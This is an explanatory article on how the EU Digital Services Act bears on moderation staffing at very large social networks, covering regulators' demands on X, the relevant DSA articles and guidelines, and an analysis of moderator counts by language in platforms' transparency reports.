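# EU demands for moderation staff at large social networks under the Digital Services Act

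## Why EU regulators began asking about moderators

The Digital Services Act (DSA), EU Regulation 2022/2065, sets duties for online services that host or pass on what their users post. Content moderation means detecting, assessing and acting on posts that are illegal or that break a platform's own rules. Software does much of this work, and moderators employed by the platform or a contractor do the rest. The DSA sets no minimum number of moderators, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, which supervises the largest platforms, accepts this. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen (2025) wrote that the law "does not prescribe any specific rules about the resources" for moderation. Officials who want a platform to hire must therefore base the demand on other duties, such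 as the duty to handle users' complaints properly.

EU regulators began demanding more moderators before the Digital Services Act's moderation duties applied. On 7 March 2023 the Financial Times reported that the EU had told Elon Musk to hire more human moderators and fact-checkers for Twitter (now X). The newspaper cited four unnamed people who knew of the talks, according to a Reuters summary that TechCentral carried the next day. Musk had bought Twitter in October 2022 and had since cut more than half of its 7,500 staff, including the whole trust and safety team in some offices. Twitter had also replaced some manual reviews with automation and, unlike Meta, employed no fact-checkers.

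Khatsenkova (2023), in *The EU tells Twitter to hire more human content moderators*, reported that Musk planned to police the site with artificial intelligence and volunteers, who cost less than moderators. The volunteers worked on Community Notes, which Techzine's *EU tells Elon Musk to add more staff to assess content* describes along with Twitter's mix of AI and human review. Khatsenkova interviewed Melissa Ingle, a data scientist who had worked on political misinformation at Twitter until the layoffs. Ingle said that Twitter carried 500 million tweets a day, that a lot still got past the algorithms, and that eight people remained of a team of 30. Having just been laid off, Ingle was hardly a neutral witness, but at that volume even a filter that misses a small share of posts misses a great many. Elishka Pirkova of the digital rights group Access Now said that platforms train their moderation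 systems mostly on English, so smaller languages get worse protection.

Commission officials had raised the issue with Twitter before the March demand. In late November 2022, after reports that Twitter had dismissed much of its European staff, Věra Jourová, the Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, tweeted that acting against disinformation "requires resources". Days later Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, held a video call with Musk. According to DW's *EU warns Elon Musk to strengthen Twitter safety controls* (2022), Breton welcomed Musk's stated intention to comply but said there was "huge work ahead", including a duty to "significantly reinforce content moderation". Musk agreed to let the Commission run a "stress test", a voluntary rehearsal of the new rules at Twitter's headquarters.

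The test took place in June 2023. *Europe just stress-tested Twitter and found it wanting* (Chan, 2023) reported that it covered child protection and the handling of disinformation, in normal and extreme conditions, and that Breton concluded "work needs to continue". He gave no details of the results, but was more specific about staff when he spoke to reporters afterwards. If the technology was not ready by 25 August, he said, Twitter would need "enough resources to match the gap" (Pigman, 2023, *Twitter warned to beef up content moderation as new rules loom*), quoted as "sufficient resources to bridge the gap" in The Brussels Times' *Twitter has until August to comply with new rules, EU warns*. He named child abuse and election disinformation as the areas that would be critical immediately.

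Breton's position was narrower than the one the Financial Times had reported in March. He set no number and told reporters that a regulator's place was to tell a company what the law is, not what to do. On this view, moderators make up for whatever the software cannot yet do. A platform with better software needs fewer of them, so the dispute becomes how good the software is and who gets to check.

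Twitter's replies were polite but vague. Its government affairs team said the company was on track to be ready, and Musk told French television that Twitter would obey any law that passed. But in May Twitter had left the EU's code of practice on disinformation, which other social networks had promised to support. The Commission could do little, because the code was voluntary and the DSA's duties for large platforms did not start until late August.

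By autumn 2023, the Commission had staffing figures from platforms' first reports under the DSA. X had 2,294 moderators for the EU, against 16,974 at YouTube and 6,125 at TikTok, according to The Star's *Musk's X has a fraction of rivals' content moderators, EU says* (2023). A senior Commission official, speaking anonymously, hoped the comparison would push X to hire and called this "peer pressure". Peer pressure is an odd tool for a regulator that can fine companies, and it makes sense only because the DSA sets no minimum number of moderators. On 18 December 2023, X became the first platform to face formal proceedings under the DSA. *Elon Musk's content moderation decisions make X the first target* (Meyer, 2023) connected the proceedings with X's loss of thousands of moderators.

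### How a platform moderates a post

Software usually examines a post first. One common method compares an uploaded image or video with a database of known illegal files, which works well for copies of child abuse material that investigators have already catalogued. For new material, platforms use classifiers, which are models that learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. A platform may choose to let the software remove posts with very high scores, leave up those with low scores, and send uncertain cases to moderators. A moderator reads the post in context, decides whether it breaks a rule, and, if it does, can remove it, add a warning label, reduce its visibility or suspend the account.

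Anyone can send a platform a notice under Article 16 of the DSA reporting that a specific item is illegal, and the platform must respond. Platforms must deal first with notices from organisations that have trusted flagger status. A platform that removes or restricts a post must give its author a statement of reasons. An author who disagrees can complain to the platform and then go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, which the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* describes as faster and cheaper than a court. A person whose notice the platform rejects can also complain.

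Under Virkkunen's reply of January 2025, platforms may use automated moderation if they are open about its use and accuracy, but qualified staff are expected to ensure fair decisions on complaints. A platform could therefore, in principle, let software handle most first decisions, but not most complaints.

How well notices and complaints work in practice is disputed. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, followed reports of illegal content through the available remedies and found that platforms had removed only 57% of it by the end of the process, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament. Internal complaints against an unfavourable decision succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. These figures come from one organisation's project and cannot be generalised to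 all notices. The falling success rate is a reason to ask about staffing, but the figures don't show whether the refusals resulted from too few moderators, bad instructions or a different reading of the law.

### Illegal content and house rules

A moderator may be applying either the law or the platform's own terms and conditions. National law, and occasionally other EU law, defines illegal content, while the DSA itself does not (Virkkunen, 2026, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*). A platform's terms can forbid much lawful content, such as nudity or spam.

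Moderators need different knowledge to judge whether a post is illegal than to enforce house rules. A platform can train moderators everywhere on one set of house rules, but what is illegal varies by country. Displaying a swastika is generally a crime in Germany, for example, while some other member states have no specific ban on the symbol, so a moderator who handles a notice from Germany needs to know some German law as well as the language. Of Breton's two priorities, child abuse material is illegal throughout the EU, but most election disinformation is lawful. Platforms act against that disinformation under their house rules or because they must reduce large-scale risks.

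House rules are also easier to change. Under Musk, Twitter stopped enforcing its policy on COVID-19 misinformation, DW noted in December 2022, and a platform that drops a rule no longer needs people to apply it. While a rule stands, however, the DSA requires the platform to enforce it diligently, objectively and proportionately. The law therefore protects people who post as well as those who complain about them. In her 2026 reply, Virkkunen credited the appeal system with the return of millions of wrongly restricted items. She also described an extra step under a separate law, the European Media Freedom Act. Since August 2025, a very large platform that wants to restrict a media outlet's content under its house rules must generally give the outlet 24 hours to reply first, and someone has to read that reply.

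### Which services carry the extra duties

Most of the rules above apply to online platforms of many sizes, with lighter requirements for small firms. The strictest apply to very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a service falls into this group if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission formally designates it. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections.

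The European Commission's first designations, in April 2023, covered 17 platforms and two search engines (*Digital Services Act*, 2023). Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations* counted five of these as social networks: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Twitter and Snapchat. YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest, which were also designated, depend on user posts too.

Three designations in 2026 widened the group beyond the familiar networks. In January the Commission added WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to a wide audience; the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) treats private messaging as a separate part of the service. On 31 August it added Roblox, a gaming platform, and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine, along with Reddit, a more conventional case (European Commission,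 *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had a declared 159.1 million EU users, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the total at 28 services.

The table lists the services people use mainly to read, watch or play what other users have made. The user numbers are the companies' own. Those for Reddit and Roblox come from Rijo, and the rest come from the 24 July 2026 version of the European Commission's list of supervised services.

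| Service | Monthly EU users (millions) | Designation | National coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 416.6 | April 2023 | Ireland |
| Facebook | 259 | April 2023 | Ireland |
| Instagram | 259 | April 2023 | Ireland |
| TikTok | 135.9 | April 2023 | Ireland |
| Pinterest | 124 | April 2023 | Ireland |
| X | 115.1 | April 2023 | Ireland |
| Snapchat | 102 | April 2023 | Netherlands |
| Reddit | 57.2 | August 2026 | Netherlands |
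| WhatsApp (Channels) | 51.7 | January 2026 | Ireland |
| Roblox | 46.6 | August 2026 | Netherlands |
| LinkedIn | 45.2 (logged in) | April 2023 | Ireland |

The Commission can withdraw a designation, as it did in May 2025 for Stripchat, a pornography site whose audience had fallen below the threshold of 45 million. Stripchat's extra duties ended four months later. LinkedIn and Roblox are close enough to the threshold that the same could happen to them, although LinkedIn also reports 132.5 million visits from people who are not logged in.

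### Who enforces the rules, and from when

The DSA entered into force in November 2022, and platforms had to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023 (Lacourt 2023, *DSA*). Its duties began to apply to the first 19 services in late August 2023 and to everyone else on 17 February 2024, when the act "came into full effect" (European Parliament, *MEPs quiz TikTok over compliance with the Digital Services Act*). A newly designated service has four months to prepare for the extra duties, so they began to apply to WhatsApp in May 2026 and will apply to Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT by January 2027.

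The Commission and the member states share enforcement of the DSA. Each state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that applies the act there. The Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán, matters most for social networks because so many have their EU headquarters in Ireland. Article 56, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, gives the state of a company's main establishment sole power over services below the threshold for very large services. Only the Commission can enforce the extra duties on very large services, including those on systemic risk. Either the Commission or the home state can enforce their ordinary duties, such as those on notices and complaints, but the home state cannot act on a suspected breach once the Commission has opened proceedings on it. A company from outside the EU can fall under a state's authority through a representative there,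 as Roblox does in the Netherlands, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission*.

A Dutch case shows how the split works when the complaint is about staff. In September 2024 TikTok dismissed its entire 300-person moderation team in the Netherlands, where it had 5.7 million monthly users. Van Sparrentak (2024), in *Lay-off of TikTok's entire content moderation team in the Netherlands*, asked the Commission whether TikTok could still handle notices and complaints, and assess risks specific to one country, without local staff who knew the language and context. Only the Commission could take up the question about risk, but the Irish coordinator could also have taken up the one about notices and complaints, since TikTok's EU company is in Ireland. The Dutch coordinator could not itself bring a case against TikTok. In January 2025 Virkkunen replied, without a yes or no to either question, that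 the Commission was in close contact with TikTok and that very large platforms should "dedicate enough resources for diligent content moderation".

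## What the law requires of moderation staff

Four provisions of the DSA are most useful to officials who think a platform has too few moderators. Article 16(6) governs how platforms handle notices, and Article 22 gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Of the four, only Article 35 mentions resources for moderation, in a list of measures a platform may take. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the act as in force.

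### Notices and trusted flaggers

Article 16(6) requires platforms to decide on notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" (Council of the European Union, 2022). A shortage of moderators can undermine every part of that standard. Decisions come late when notices arrive faster than staff can clear them. Moderators who cannot read a post's language, or have no time to check its context, are not deciding diligently and may treat identical posts differently.

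Article 16(6) of the DSA requires platforms to handle notices of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". Lawmakers left "timely" undefined on purpose, according to Husovec (2024) in *Fair Moderation Process*, a chapter of a legal book on the DSA. Amendments in the European Parliament would have set a deadline of 24 hours, or 30 minutes for illegal broadcasts of live events, and Germany asked for 24 hours in the Council, where national governments negotiate. Neither proposal was adopted, so regulators and courts must judge each case on its facts. The law article *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements under Art. 16(6)* examines what the four adjectives require.

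Recital 87 comes closest to setting a numerical standard. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties. Recital 87 cites a benchmark from a voluntary 2016 code on hate speech, under which platforms process valid notifications in less than 24 hours. It adds that other kinds of illegal content may need more or less time.

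Husovec also argues that a platform doesn't breach Article 16 if it handles a notice properly but reaches the wrong answer, although it may be liable for the content under other law. HateAid's finding that platforms removed only 57% of the illegal content it followed therefore doesn't prove a breach by itself. Better evidence would be a pattern that points to a faulty process, such as notices in one language waiting weeks while those in another take a day, or identical posts receiving opposite decisions. A platform must also tell the sender if it used automation on a notice, so rejections that arrive within seconds and don't mention automation deserve a closer look.

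Outsiders can collect much of this evidence. When someone submits a notice with electronic contact details, the platform must confirm receipt and later report its decision, both without undue delay. A civil society group that sends a few hundred notices can therefore record both dates for each and compare delays across languages. Platforms must also report a median handling time, but a median can hide long delays in one language. If 95% of notices get a decision in under ten hours, the median is under ten hours even if the other 5% wait a month.

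Article 16 covers only notices of illegal content. Article 14(4) requires platforms to enforce their own rules diligently but, as Husovec notes, it does not require timeliness. A slow response to lawful abuse or spam is therefore harder to challenge than a slow response to a death threat.

Article 22 requires platforms other than small ones to take the technical and organisational measures needed to give trusted flaggers' notices priority and decide on them "without undue delay". This could mean a separate queue with its own staff. The duty covers only notices within a flagger's designated area of expertise. A sign of a breach would be that trusted flaggers wait about as long as everyone else. Part of the evidence would come from the reports that flaggers must publish at least once a year, which count their notices by platform, type of content and action taken. These reports need not include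 waiting times, so a flagger who suspects understaffing would need to record those too.

Trusted flaggers' priority only affects the order in which a platform handles notices. A platform with far too few moderators could meet this requirement by handling flaggers' notices first and letting all the others wait, though the delay would breach Article 16(6). Husovec observes that German organisations are unlikely to police hate speech in Slovak or Danish, so each country needs its own flaggers. Where a country has none, the language with the weakest moderation may also have the least evidence of the problem.

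### Assessing and reducing risk

Articles 34 and 35 give the Commission broader grounds for enforcement because they cover a very large platform's moderation system as a whole. At least once a year, a platform must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" its systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. It must consider how its moderation system influences each risk and take account of "specific regional or linguistic aspects". Under Recital 84, it should also examine "allocated resources".

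A platform could breach Article 34 if its assessment describes moderation in general terms without examining whether enough competent people cover each language, or claims that staffing is adequate without data to support it. The main evidence is the assessment and its supporting documents, which the platform must keep for at least three years and give to the Commission or the home state's coordinator on request. The regulator does not have to show that anyone was harmed, so Article 34 is probably the easiest of the four provisions to enforce on staffing. The Commission faulted an assessment of this kind in its July 2026 decision against the marketplace AliExpress.

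Article 34 requires a platform to assess its systemic risks every year, and between those assessments only before it launches "functionalities" likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Dismissing 300 moderators, as TikTok did in the Netherlands, is not obviously launching a functionality, although replacing them with new software might be. A platform could therefore cut staff just after an assessment and not have to analyse the effect for almost a year. Its measures to reduce risks under Article 35 would still have to work in the meantime.

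Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures that fit the risks the platform has found. These "may include", among other things, design changes and age checks. Point (c) covers moderation processes, including the speed and quality of handling notices, and "dedicated resources for content moderation". Recital 87 is more explicit about staff and mentions moderation personnel, "their training and local expertise".

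Because the list is optional, a platform can answer a demand for moderators by, for example, improving its software or changing its recommendations so that fewer people see unchecked posts. The Commission would have to show that the measures taken did not reduce the risk enough and that doing more was reasonable. Useful evidence would include harmful posts that stayed up after notices, error rates by language, and internal requests for staff that managers turned down. Recital 86 also ties proportionality to the provider's economic capacity, so a company with billions in profit will struggle to argue that it cannot afford a few dozen more moderators.

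Even in an emergency, the Commission cannot set the number of moderators a platform must have. Article 36 lets it require very large platforms to respond to a serious threat to public security or public health, if the board of national coordinators recommends this. Such a decision lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it once by up to three more. Recital 91 gives extra moderation resources as an example of a response, but under Article 36 the choice of specific measures "shall remain with the provider".

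### What Commission guidance adds

Article 42 requires very large platforms to report their moderators by language, but none of the four provisions specifies which languages moderators must know or what hours they must cover. The most detailed guidance on both is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which deals with elections. It recommends "adequate content moderation resources with local language capacity" and knowledge of the national or regional context. Before each election, platforms should consider setting up a dedicated team, proportionate to the risk, that includes people with expertise in the country concerned. Election measures should be working at least one to six months before the electoral period, depending on the risk, and continue for at least a month after the vote.

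The Commission suggests covering all hours with a "follow the sun" model, in which offices around the world work in different time zones. This does not ensure that the moderators on duty can read every language needed. An office in Singapore is open when it is night in Tallinn, but it is unlikely to employ anyone who reads Estonian.

The guidelines also recommend that platforms conduct an internal review after each election and include the average and distribution of response times to flagged content. The distribution would show the slow minority of cases that a median hides. The Commission may require platforms to submit these reports confidentially.

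The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are based on Article 28, which applies to platforms that minors can access, except small ones. Taylor Wessing's *European Commission guidelines on protection of minors under the Digital Services Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that moderation should include human review. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors under the DSA* lists better moderation and reporting tools, with prompt feedback, among the measures.

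In January 2025 the Commission and the board of national coordinators brought a revised version of the hate speech code cited in recital 87 into the DSA's framework as a code of conduct. Its signatories commit to trying to review, within 24 hours, at least two thirds of hate speech notices from designated monitoring organisations.

Only the articles of the DSA bind platforms. A platform does not break the law merely by departing from the European Commission's guidelines, but they carry some weight. In its guidance on minors, *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), the Commission declares that it will apply the guidelines, which limits its own discretion and lets platforms hold it to them. Following them does not guarantee compliance, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret Article 28 with authority. The Commission also warns very large platforms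 that these measures may not be enough to comply with Articles 34 and 35. It made weaker claims for its election guidelines, whose measures it called best practices "at this moment in time" and may amend or withdraw.

Signing the hate speech code is voluntary, but Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the auditor must check their commitments under codes of conduct as well as their legal duties. The auditor will probably notice if a signatory regularly misses the 24-hour target, and the Commission could use that finding as evidence under Article 35.

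### An election without a moderator for the language

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires a very large social network's risk assessment to consider effects on elections, the influence of its moderation system and linguistic differences between member states. No article outright forbids a network from having no moderator who reads Estonian four months before Estonia's parliamentary election. But if the network's latest risk assessment doesn't deal with Estonian, it has probably breached Article 34, even if no false or threatening posts have appeared.

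If the assessment instead admits the gap, Article 35 requires an effective response, though not necessarily a new employee. The network could hire a contractor, pay Estonian fact-checkers, or combine machine translation with moderators who know the country's politics. Proportionality works against the argument that Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, is too small to justify the expense. A handful of reviewers costs very little for a company with at least 45 million users in the EU. Under recital 79, platforms should also consider how hard a harm is to reverse, and a distorted election is very hard to reverse.

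The election guidelines help define what "effective" means. Four months before the election, the network should at least be assembling a team with Estonian expertise. It may choose another method, but in practice it would have to explain why that method works equally well.

The handling of notices shows what happens when a network has no team that knows the local language. For example, a user in Tallinn might report a post that calls for violence against a candidate. Software translates the post into English, and a moderator abroad misses the slang and rejects the notice eleven days later. One such case is a mistake, but if forty out of sixty similar notices were wrongly rejected after similar delays while German ones took a day, the network would have trouble calling its process timely or diligent under Article 16(6). If an Estonian trusted flagger sent some of the notices, Article 22 would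 apply as well. If users challenged the rejections, the network would have a further problem, because Article 20(6) requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise decisions on complaints.

Article 16 covers a post that gives the wrong date for the vote only if the post breaks Estonian or EU law. If it doesn't, the case falls under Articles 34 and 35, so the Estonian coordinator could only gather examples and pass them to the Commission.

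The network's best defence would be test results, since without them the Commission would have to rely on the network's own assurances. If its software and translation catch violations in Estonian about as well as in German, with no more wrongful removals, having no Estonian-speaking moderator may be a reasonable choice for first decisions.

### Why the law sets no minimum number

A minimum headcount would be much easier to enforce. Platforms would know the requirement in advance, anyone could check their published staff figures against it, and the Commission could act without obtaining thousands of internal documents. Under Articles 34 and 35, by contrast, the platform is the first to assess its own risks and holds most of the evidence.

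Headcount is a poor measure of whether moderation works. Under a rule of one moderator for every 50,000 monthly users, X, which now has 115.1 million users, would need 2,302 moderators, almost exactly the 2,294 that a Commission official thought too few in 2023. YouTube would need 8,332, about half the number it reported that year. X could meet the rule without employing anyone who reads Estonian, and a platform that halved its moderators' workload with better software would still need just as many of them. Requiring more moderators per user would have the same faults and cost more.

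Like the DSA that followed it, Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) did not fix a number of moderators, but it did set deadlines. Social networks had to remove manifestly illegal content within 24 hours and other illegal content within seven days. The law regulated results and left each company to work out how many people it needed. Its deadlines were also far easier to check than the DSA's requirement to act in a "timely" manner.

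A platform can meet removal deadlines with fewer staff if its reporting form is hard to find, because it then receives fewer notices. In July 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million under NetzDG for a flawed transparency report and a reporting form they considered too hidden, rather than for late removals. The DSA requires reporting forms to be easy to find and use. According to Husovec, platforms may also no longer cap the number of notices from one sender just to limit their workload.

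Deadlines also encourage platforms to remove content before assessing it properly. France's Avia law imposed a 24-hour limit with criminal penalties, and in June 2020 the French Constitutional Council struck it down for interfering with freedom of expression. According to Husovec, member states can no longer set such limits because the DSA leaves the meaning of "timely" to case-by-case judgement. Only the EU legislature can set a fixed deadline, as it did for terrorist content.

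A duty judged by risk and results therefore seems right for the total number of moderators, but it is less convincing for languages. Article 14(6) already obliges very large platforms to publish their terms and conditions in the official languages of every member state where they operate. Lawmakers could also have required at least one qualified reviewer for each of those languages. That rule would cost little and would settle the Estonian case without an argument about effectiveness, although one person cannot cover nights and weekends.

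### Does pressure to moderate remove lawful speech?

A platform that fears fines for leaving illegal posts up, and expects little trouble for taking lawful ones down, has a reason to remove anything doubtful. Husovec reports that the DSA's negotiators considered a duty to remove illegal content after a notice but rejected it because they feared that platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe. Article 16 therefore requires a proper decision on a notice, but not removal. Platforms still face some pressure to remove content, because they can lose their protection from liability for clearly illegal content if they ignore it after a notice.

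The figures on removals are consistent with the objection but don't prove it. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements of reasons that very large platforms filed over ten days in November 2023. Platforms cited a breach of their own terms in 99.8% of them and illegality in 0.2%. The companies write these terms themselves, so official pressure can have an effect without any change in the law. However, more than half of the statements came from Google Shopping, so the sample is weaker evidence about social networks than its size suggests. Platforms may also cite their terms when a post is illegal too, because that avoids a legal analysis.

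The act also protects people who post. Article 14(4) requires platforms to have regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, when they enforce their own rules. A platform that restricts a post must give the user specific reasons and at least six months to complain free of charge. If the user then wins before an out-of-court body, the platform pays that body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. Article 34 lists negative effects on freedom of expression among the systemic risks, so very large platforms must assess and reduce the risk of removing too much as well as too little.

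The DSA's appeal safeguards apply only after a platform has restricted content, and they mostly help people who complain. Out-of-court dispute bodies cannot impose a binding settlement. The millions of restored items that Virkkunen credited to the appeal system can be cited as evidence that appeals work or that platforms restrict too much, because each item had been wrongly restricted.

The objection applies less to demands for staff than to demands for speed or removals. A platform with no Estonian reviewer will probably miss threats and delete jokes, and a competent reviewer should reduce both mistakes. The objection is stronger when officials ask for more people to deal with election disinformation, as Breton did with Twitter, because most of that material is lawful and moderators have no legal standard to apply. In its election guidelines, the Commission asks platforms to show that their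 decisions do not affect the equality of candidates or disproportionately favour certain views. Moderators who know the country are better able to meet that test than a remote team, but they also have their own political opinions.

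## Reading the published staff figures

Very large platforms publish their moderation figures twice a year in transparency reports, which include the number of moderators for each language. X's report for the second half of 2025 listed zero for Estonian. Most entries are harder to interpret, because platforms count moderators in ways that can make a team look larger or more European than it is.

### What platforms must publish

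Under Article 42(2)(a) of the DSA, a very large platform must state how many people it dedicates to moderating its service in the EU, broken down by official language. The figure must include people who handle complaints and notices, including notices from trusted flaggers. Under point (b), the platform must describe these people's qualifications and language skills, and the training and support it gives them. Article 42(3) also requires it to report its number of monthly users in each member state.

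Platforms publish reports at least every six months, and a newly designated service has six months to produce its first, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Reddit and Roblox therefore have until the end of February 2027 to publish theirs. Article 42 does not require platforms to state how many hours their moderators work, where they are, or how many posts they review in each language.

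Until mid-2025 each platform chose the layout of its reports, and its reporting period depended on when the European Commission had designated it as very large. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) standardised both for data collected from 1 July 2025. Very large platforms now all report on January to June and July to December, and must publish within two months of the end of each period. They fill in a common template as a spreadsheet or CSV file, so that software can read it. Reports must stay public for at least five years. A platform may correct a report, but it must mark the new version and keep the old one available.

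The template has a quantitative part with numbered sections and a qualitative part for text. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish page for Snapchat's report, provides each section as a separate file, which makes it easy to see where the staffing information is.

| Part of the template | Snapchat's file | What the platform enters |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1.6, automated moderation | `8_automated_means` | Accuracy figures by official language |
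| Section 1.7, human resources | `9_human_resources` | Internal and external moderators, with a breakdown by official language |
| Section 1.8, users | `10_AMAR` | Average monthly users in each member state |
| Qualitative template | `11_qualitative` | Text on moderators' qualifications, training and support |

The new rules also let a platform count a moderator under a language only if that person has reached level B2, the fourth of six levels on the common European scale. A B2 reader can follow a newspaper article but may well miss the slang in a threat, so the count doesn't guarantee that moderators have the local knowledge that recital 87 mentions.

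The text on qualifications is harder to use than the numbers. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2025, the last in its old format, describes classroom training, supervised work on live cases, refresher sessions and access to mental health professionals. Moderators check a reported post against X's own rules first and against local law only if it passes. They can escalate doubtful cases to specialists, some of whom know the language. These descriptions don't include how many moderators know the law of any particular country. The most informative item is a table of experience, in which 422 people, about a third of those listed, had been in their current role for less than a year.

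X also says it hired for the languages that were most common in the reports its moderators review. This method could be circular, because users who never get a sensible answer in their own language may stop reporting.

### The counts for eight networks

The table below gives staff counts for July to December 2025. Platforms published their reports for the first half of 2026 in August, but the table uses the earlier period because a Danish government centre has compared all eight networks for those months. The comparison appears in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (roughly, "a glossy picture of transparency"), published in 2026 by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. German represents the large languages, Dutch the medium-sized and Estonian the small.

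| Service | Total moderators | German | Dutch | Estonian | EU languages covered, of 24 (change since 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (one shared team) | 7,704 | 659 | 131 | 3 | 23 (−1) |
| TikTok | 3,674 | 366 | 55 | 4 | 22 (0) |
| LinkedIn | 1,460 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 12 (+5) |
| Snapchat | 1,430 | 89 | 57 | 0 | 13 (+1) |
| X | 1,059 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 9 (0) |
| Pinterest | 424 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 8 (−3) |
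| YouTube | Not stated | 316 | 136 | 11 | 23 (+1) |

No network covers all 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram list anyone for Maltese, and that is one person. TikTok has nobody for Maltese or Irish, yet Euronews (2024) reported that it claimed to cover at least one official language of every member state. The claim can be true because English is also an official language in Malta and Ireland.

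X has made the largest cuts to its moderation staff of the three networks whose totals a Commission official compared in autumn 2023. It reported 2,294 moderators then and 1,849 in 2024, a fall that led the Commission to send it questions. By mid-2025 it had 1,275, and its total for the second half of that year was less than half the 2023 figure. One of the other two networks also began cutting moderators soon after the comparison.

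TikTok's total rose from 6,125 to 6,354 in the first half of 2024, then fell by about 40%. In the first half of 2026 it was 3,738, which was 64 more than six months earlier, according to Social Media Today. TikTok reported the 55 Dutch speakers in the table a year after dismissing its team in the Netherlands. Euronews counted six Estonian speakers at TikTok in 2024, and there are now four.

YouTube reported 16,974 moderators in 2023 but no longer gives a total. Its language entries for late 2025 add up to 6,324, which is more than 60% lower. YouTube may have changed whom it counts, and the B2 language rule could have excluded moderators who still work there. A regulator would need YouTube's explanation before concluding that it had cut staff.

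For Meta, Snapchat, LinkedIn and Pinterest, the Danish study allows a narrower comparison, of Danish-speaking moderation staff in late 2023 and late 2025. Snapchat went from 15 to 56 and YouTube from 18 to 24. TikTok fell from 27 to 11, although the study estimates that children aged 8 to 17 account for 43% of the time people in Denmark spend on it. Pinterest lost its only Danish speaker, and LinkedIn and X had none in either year. Meta had 25 both times, but the first version of its 2023 report gave six, which would make its Danish-speaking staff appear to have quadrupled. Corrections continue under the new rules. In April 2026 Snap released version 2.0 of its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) for the second half of 2025, five weeks after the original.

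Small counts are also unstable. X's report for April to September 2025 listed one person each for Croatian, Latvian and Polish, the first language of more than 35 million people in the EU. None of the three languages appeared in its next report. Three departures, or three people who fell short of B2 proficiency, would be enough to explain the change.

### Users per moderator in two languages

Raw moderator counts favour widely spoken languages, so the natural next step is to calculate users per moderator. That ratio depends heavily on the user count, as YouTube's Danish and Dutch figures show.

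YouTube reported 8 million monthly users in Denmark and 24 moderators who read Danish, or about 333,000 users per moderator. For the Netherlands, it reported 47 million users and 136 moderators who read Dutch, or about 346,000 per moderator. On these figures, YouTube staffs the two languages almost equally relative to user numbers.

The Dutch figure is too high for a country of about 18 million residents. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, identified it as an outlier even after allowing for businesses and tourists. Denmark's figure is also too high, since the country has only about 6 million residents. YouTube counts accounts, so a person with three accounts is counted three times.

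Denmark has 250,000 residents per moderator and the Netherlands about 132,000, so Dutch looks nearly twice as well staffed. This comparison overstates YouTube's Dutch staffing, because the same moderators presumably also serve Belgium's Dutch speakers, about 6.5 million people. Including them raises the Dutch figure to about 180,000, which still leaves Danish with about 40% more people per moderator.

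Inflated user numbers also distort comparisons over time. Between 2023 and 2025, YouTube increased its Danish-reading staff by a third, but moderators per million users fell slightly because its reported Danish users grew from 5.4 million to 8 million. Denmark's population barely changed in that time. When a platform reports more users than a country has residents, it is safer to calculate staff per resident for a language spoken mainly in that country.

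Either ratio is useful for comparing languages within one platform, but neither shows whether 24 people are enough. That depends on how much Danish material needs review and how long each item takes.

### How the counts mislead

A platform's language entries can add up to more than its stated total, because it may count a moderator under every language they read. Snapchat's entries sum to 1,939 against a total of 1,430, so at least 509 of them are for people already counted under another language. A moderator who reads Danish, Swedish and English can appear three times, but may have no time for Danish posts on a busy day in Sweden. LinkedIn and Pinterest count every moderator as an English reader, so their English figures are the size of the whole moderation workforce, not the number of people who work on English posts.

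TikTok's language entries add up to 3,202, which is 472 below its total, so at least 472 moderators are not listed under any EU language. Some of them probably review material that requires no language skills, such as silent videos. Euronews reported that in early 2024 TikTok cut its English, French and German moderators while adding staff with no specific language. These staff can do useful work, like identifying nude images, but their number doesn't show how well a platform can judge a threat in Estonian.

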